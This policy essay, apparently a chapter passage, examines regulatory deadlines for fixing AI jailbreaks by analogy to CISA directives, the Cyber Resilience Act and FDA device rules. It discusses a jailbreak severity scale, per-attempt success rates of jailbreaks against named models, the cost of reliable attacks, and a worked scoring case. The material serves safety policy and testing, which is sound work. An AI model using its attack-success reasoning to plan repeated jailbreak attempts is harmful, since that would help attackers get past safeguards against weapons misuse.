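In November 2021 CISA's directive *BOD 22-01* created a catalogue of flaws that attackers had used and ordered civilian federal agencies to fix them. Agencies had two weeks to fix a recent flaw and six months to fix an older one. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update from the maker, so a demonstration alone cannot start the deadline. The duty fell on the agencies that used the software, not on its makers, so an agency that could not update a product had to remove it from its network.

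A catalogue like this would miss nearly all jailbreaks, because most have no CVE number and only the developer can fix a hosted model.

CISA (2026) replaced the directive in June with BOD 26-04, whose deadlines bind agencies from 7 December. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four factors that now determine how long an agency has to fix a flaw: whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether the attack gives partial or total control. The table shows six of the 16 possible combinations, drawn from SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, Cybersecurity Dive and Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

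| Can outsiders reach the system? | In the catalogue? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |
| Yes | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| No | No | No | Partial | Next scheduled upgrade |

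CISA no longer always waits for a flaw to be exploited before requiring a quick fix. If an automated attack could take total control of an exposed system, the federal agency running it has three days to fix the flaw, even when there is no sign that anyone has used it. An agency that takes the vulnerable system off the internet gets more time. The deadline therefore takes temporary safeguards into account, as arguably should have happened with Sprint's network block for the Jeeps.

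The strictest deadlines should apply to few flaws. Tenable reports that when CISA analysed one large agency, 1% of cases fell under the three-day deadline and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. But Cybersecurity Dive points out that vendors sometimes need more than three days to write a patch, so an agency might have to disconnect a critical system while it waits. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noted that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not yet listed.

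### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products sold in the European Union to meet 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) explains that the reporting duty covers products already on the market, but most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Until then, the Act does not oblige a manufacturer to repair a flaw that a researcher has demonstrated.

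The reporting period starts when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation, even if it learns from a customer's complaint or a news report, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. But manufacturers need not search their older products for problems, so a manufacturer that pays little attention may report an exploitation late because it learned of it late. TechTarget says manufacturers need not report a flaw that is patched before anyone exploits it, which gives them some reason to act quickly on a demonstrated attack.

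Reports go to a national computer-security team, which normally shares them at once with its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting says the team may delay sharing them in exceptional circumstances, on security grounds. An AI scheme would need a similar exception for unfixed jailbreaks.

### Pacemakers and "uncontrolled" risk

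The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted for a decade that a flaw in a medical device may need fixing before anyone exploits it. In *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), it asks manufacturers to consider how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt. The FDA recognised that manufacturers would struggle to estimate the probability of an attack, and suggested they score how exploitable the flaw is instead. If an unacceptable risk of harm to patients remains after existing safeguards, the risk is "uncontrolled" and the manufacturer should act.

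Under this non-binding guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce its usual requirement that manufacturers report the correction if the flaw has caused no known deaths or serious injuries. To qualify, the manufacturer must also tell customers within 30 days of learning about the flaw, distribute a fix within 60 days, and belong to an organisation that shares information about threats.

Congress made part of this approach compulsory in December 2022, when it added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company seeking approval for a device that can connect to the internet must now submit a plan for finding and dealing with flaws, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. The company must patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle.

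The best-known case began in August 2016, when the investment firm Muddy Waters published security research by the company MedSec on heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. Muddy Waters had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall. St. Jude denied the claims and sued. A year later, after Abbott had bought St. Jude, the FDA approved new software for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, and Abbott carried out the update as a recall. The FDA knew of no patients harmed by an attack.

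Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. Based on earlier updates, Abbott estimated that 0.003% of devices would stop working completely and 0.023% would lose their settings. At those rates, if all 465,000 patients had accepted the update, about 14 pacemakers would have failed and about 107 would have lost their settings. The FDA advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors and did not recommend replacing the devices. A regulator can therefore act on a demonstrated attack without requiring every user to accept the fix.

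| Scheme | Can a demonstration start the duty? | Who must act? | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's 2021 directive | No | Agencies that use the software | Two weeks or six months |
| BOD 26-04 | Yes | Agencies that use the software | From three days to the next upgrade |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | No | Manufacturer | 24 hours for the first warning |
| Cyber Resilience Act, repairs | Yes, from December 2027 | Manufacturer | No fixed number of days |
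| FDA guidance | Yes, if the risk is uncontrolled | Manufacturer | 30 days to warn, 60 to fix |

The FDA's test suits AI models best because it puts the duty on the maker and accounts for how bad the harm could be. BOD 26-04 has the better timetable because it reserves the shortest deadlines for the most dangerous flaws. To combine that test and timetable for AI, a regulator would need a way to tell a dangerous jailbreak from a trivial one.

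### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score or zero |
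|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts | Nothing beyond the tools attackers already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many tasks and targets | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

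The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Otherwise the total gives a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but nobody may lower. The assessor might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to block the technique.

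Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker a real advantage. The same jailbreak now scores zero for capability gain, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

A score therefore goes out of date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, sees the same problem with fixed danger thresholds. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become "commonplace defensive practice."

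### What the scale and NHTSA's factors leave out

The five factors that NHTSA proposed in 2016 for judging hacking flaws in cars overlap only partly with Anthropic's axes.

| NHTSA factor | Closest axis | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Time since discovery | None | The scale ignores how long the developer has known |
| Expertise needed | Ease of weaponization | This axis counts skill with AI models; hacking skill comes under capability gain |
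| Accessibility of knowledge about the system | Discoverability | NHTSA asked about the system, the scale asks about the technique |
| Window of opportunity | None | A hosted model is usually open to attack at any hour |
| Equipment needed | None | An attacker may need only an account |
| None | Capability gain | NHTSA did not ask what attackers could already do |
| None | Breadth | NHTSA did not ask how many targets one method reaches |

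NHTSA's factors estimate only the likelihood of an attack, and the agency weighed the severity of the harm separately. It had little reason to ask whether attackers could use other tools, because a stranger has no ordinary tool for disabling a car's brakes from another city. Anthropic's scale does consider alternatives, but it has other gaps. A jailbreak that the developer has left open for six months scores the same as one reported yesterday. The scale also doesn't measure whether the developer's monitoring would catch an attacker in time, and it covers only cybersecurity, so a regulator would need another scale for biological weapons.

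Adding the scores together can also rank a minor technique above a dangerous one. Suppose every axis ran from 0 to 4. A well-known trick that barely helps attackers might score 1 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, and 4 each for ease and discoverability, a total of 11. A secret technique that gives expert-level help with many kinds of attack might score 4, 4, 2 and 0 on the same axes, a total of 10. An assessor could raise the secret technique's score but could not lower the well-known trick's.

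### Criticism and a later version

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers the proposal in light of two decades of scoring software flaws. The closest precedent is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates those flaws from 0 to 10. Its record is a reason not to base deadlines on a severity score alone. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust told SecurityWeek that CISA was right to stop using CVSS to set priorities, arguing that even a flaw scored 10 is "operationally ineffective" if attackers cannot use it to gain the privileges they need.

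Other critics are more concerned about who does the scoring. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Adam Gleave and co-authors, describes the experience of FAR.AI, the non-profit Gleave leads, which tests models for many developers before release. It says that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and do not promise to act. FAR.AI has better contacts than most testers, so an unknown researcher can expect a weaker response.

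Hackers and developers can disagree sharply about whether an attack has been demonstrated, as they did over Fable 5. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information from the model about subjects including explosives and cybersecurity. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company may have been right, but it was judging a claim against its own product.

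In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system resembles CVSS and considers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match Anthropic's, which suggests that developers are converging on what to measure. An industry body's rating does not settle who applies it or what a developer must do at each level.

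### How fixing a model differs from repairing a car

Unlike the update that closed the Jeep's open port, a new safety classifier only makes an attack succeed less often, and an attacker can try again. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical weapons. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

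As with a fake road sign, an attacker needs only one success, so the same simplified calculation applies if attempts are independent. Ten attempts would give an attacker a 13% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 44% chance against Gemini 4 Neon, and 50 attempts would raise those chances to 51% and 95%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and some requests may never work. But the calculation shows why a developer may gain more from banning an account after a few blocked attempts than from a slightly better classifier.

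A fix can also take away something users need. The classifier that ended the Fable 5 suspension blocked harmless coding requests more often, whereas closing the Jeep's port did not affect how it drove. The pacemaker update is a closer comparison, since it put some patients at risk to protect them all.

AI developers can make repairs faster than carmakers. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent within one business day, whereas the Jeep recall took more than a year. A three-day deadline for putting a temporary safeguard on a hosted model is therefore realistic, even though it would be hopeless for cars.

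A duty to fix a model after release does little for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can publish a corrected version, withdraw the old one from its own site and warn people, but it cannot change copies on other people's computers. Users can also strip out safeguards by training the model further. For these models, a duty to fix has to apply before release, while the developer still has the only copy.

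### How could someone check the fix?

An independent tester should repeat the reported attack and then try versions the developer has not seen, because a figure like the 99% Anthropic reported for its new Fable 5 classifier covers only one technique. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they do not end up in models' training data, and an official tester could do the same.

The number of attempts matters too. If a tester makes 300 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%, by the same 3/N rule that applied to the Jeep fleet. With 30 failed attempts, the tester could conclude only that the rate is probably below about 10%.

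Another measure is how much an attacker must spend to jailbreak a model reliably. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of this on four models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each reliably jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not reliably jailbroken. Yet the UK AI Security Institute, which had privileged access, had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours. A passing result therefore means little unless the tester states its budget and how much access it had.

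The tester also needs to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. Otherwise a developer could pass every test by making the model refuse nearly everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. To check a particular fix, the tester should give the model the same harmless requests before and after the fix, drawn from the work it is most likely to disrupt.

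Finally, every fix needs a review date. A later update to the model may reopen the flaw, and a safeguard that made sense when it was added in a hurry may prove too broad. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards about two months after launch, but no rule required it to reconsider them.

### Proposals to make fixes compulsory

The European Commission can already request the withdrawal of a dangerous model, and bills in Congress would let officials block or suspend one. Other proposals would set the standard a model's safeguards have to meet. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government scientists define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, an approach borrowed from nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and a company that hid a known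 risk would face penalties. A jailbreak could then show that a model's safeguards fell short of what its level requires, and the developer would have to improve them.

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its leaderboard. The standard consists entirely of defences that some developers already use, which makes it hard for a developer to argue that compliance is impossible. It also limits the standard to what the industry has chosen to do so far.

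Anthropic wants common rules "codified in strong regulation" and applied equally to frontier developers, but its own commitment sets a deadline only for the most severe jailbreaks. It promises to start deploying temporary safeguards against these as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, by which time the best moment to act has passed.

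The US government has also created a body that could coordinate repairs. The June 2026 executive order called for a clearinghouse to help scan for, confirm and fix software vulnerabilities. In an article quoted by *Policy Pulse*, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne warned that it could become one that "functions like a committee", gathering information and then stalling. A clearinghouse without deadlines, or without the power to enforce them, would be open to that criticism.

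### Three objections

Like a duty to report, a duty to fix may lead developers to look less hard for flaws. Arnold and Llerena favour regular reports as well as minimum testing requirements, citing the testing organisation METR's argument that regular reports reduce the temptation to rush assessments before a launch. A duty to fix is less vulnerable to this problem than a duty to report a developer's own findings, because outsiders' findings can trigger it too. A developer that skips its own tests would still have to fix flaws found by FAR.AI or a university. This works only if outsiders have access to the model, so the law should also stop developers from closing the accounts of testers who follow the rules.

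Rivals could file dozens of reports before a competitor's launch, or leak one to damage its reputation. Muddy Waters stood to profit from the pacemaker report, but the FDA still had to deal with the flaws. A regulator should likewise judge AI reports by whether the finding is real, whatever the reporter's motive. It can protect developers by starting the deadline only after a neutral body has reproduced the attack, and by keeping the details confidential until there is a fix. It could also require reporters to disclose financial interests and penalise those who knowingly file false reports.

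The objection about gaming scores is the hardest to answer. A zero for capability gain ends the process, so a developer has a strong incentive to search for an existing tool that can do roughly the same thing. It could also present one universal jailbreak as several narrow ones. The floor rule prevents anyone from lowering a finished score, but it doesn't prevent a low initial score. A neutral body should therefore do the scoring, using a published list of comparison tools. It should also ignore whether the reporter has kept the technique secret, or reporters will have a reason to publish early. A developer could appeal, but any temporary safeguard should stay in place during the appeal.

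### One finding from report to closure

Suppose a law gives a government testing body the power to score jailbreaks and set deadlines. The body scores each jailbreak from 0 to 4 on each of Anthropic's four axes. Totals of 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16 correspond to levels 1 to 4. At level 3, the developer has three days to add a temporary safeguard and 30 days to pass a retest. At level 2, it has 60 days to pass a retest and doesn't need a temporary safeguard. At level 0, it doesn't have to do anything. These bands and deadlines are invented for the example.

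To pass, the fix must stop 300 attempts that the developer has not seen, and it may raise false refusals by no more than one percentage point.

| Day | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An outside tester sends the finding to the developer and the testing body | The developer confirms receipt |
| 2 | The testing body reproduces and scores it | 3 for capability gain, 3 for breadth, 3 for ease and 1 for discoverability: a total of 10, or level 3 |
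| 5 | The temporary safeguard is due | The developer restricts the affected requests |
| 20 | The developer submits a permanent fix | The restriction stays in place |
| 24 | First retest | 12 of 300 new attempts succeed (4%), so the fix fails |
| 31 | Second retest, with 300 different attempts | None succeeds, and false refusals rise from 2.0% to 2.6%, so the fix passes |
| 32 | The testing body closes the case | The developer lifts the restriction, and the body publishes a summary without the method |
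| 122 | Review | The body repeats both tests and asks whether a narrower safeguard would do |

The retest on day 24 matters most. The developer had probably blocked the original attack, and if the retest had not included new variants, the case would have closed with a 4% success rate. If the second retest had also failed, the temporary restriction would have stayed in place and the developer would have faced a penalty after day 32.

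Now suppose that weaker public models can already do everything the jailbreak unlocked equally well. Capability gain falls from 3 to 0, scoring stops, and the finding drops to level 0. The developer has no obligation, although the technique is as broad and easy as before. If the weaker models can do only part of the work, capability gain might fall to 1. The total would then be 8, or level 2, and the developer would have 60 days.

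The result should also depend on why the weaker models can do it. If anyone can download them, level 0 is reasonable, because attackers don't need the hosted model. But if the comparison is with another hosted model whose safeguards were broken for under $300, using it as the baseline would excuse every developer because one was careless. In that case, the testing body should score the finding as if the other model were secure, and open a second case against its developer.
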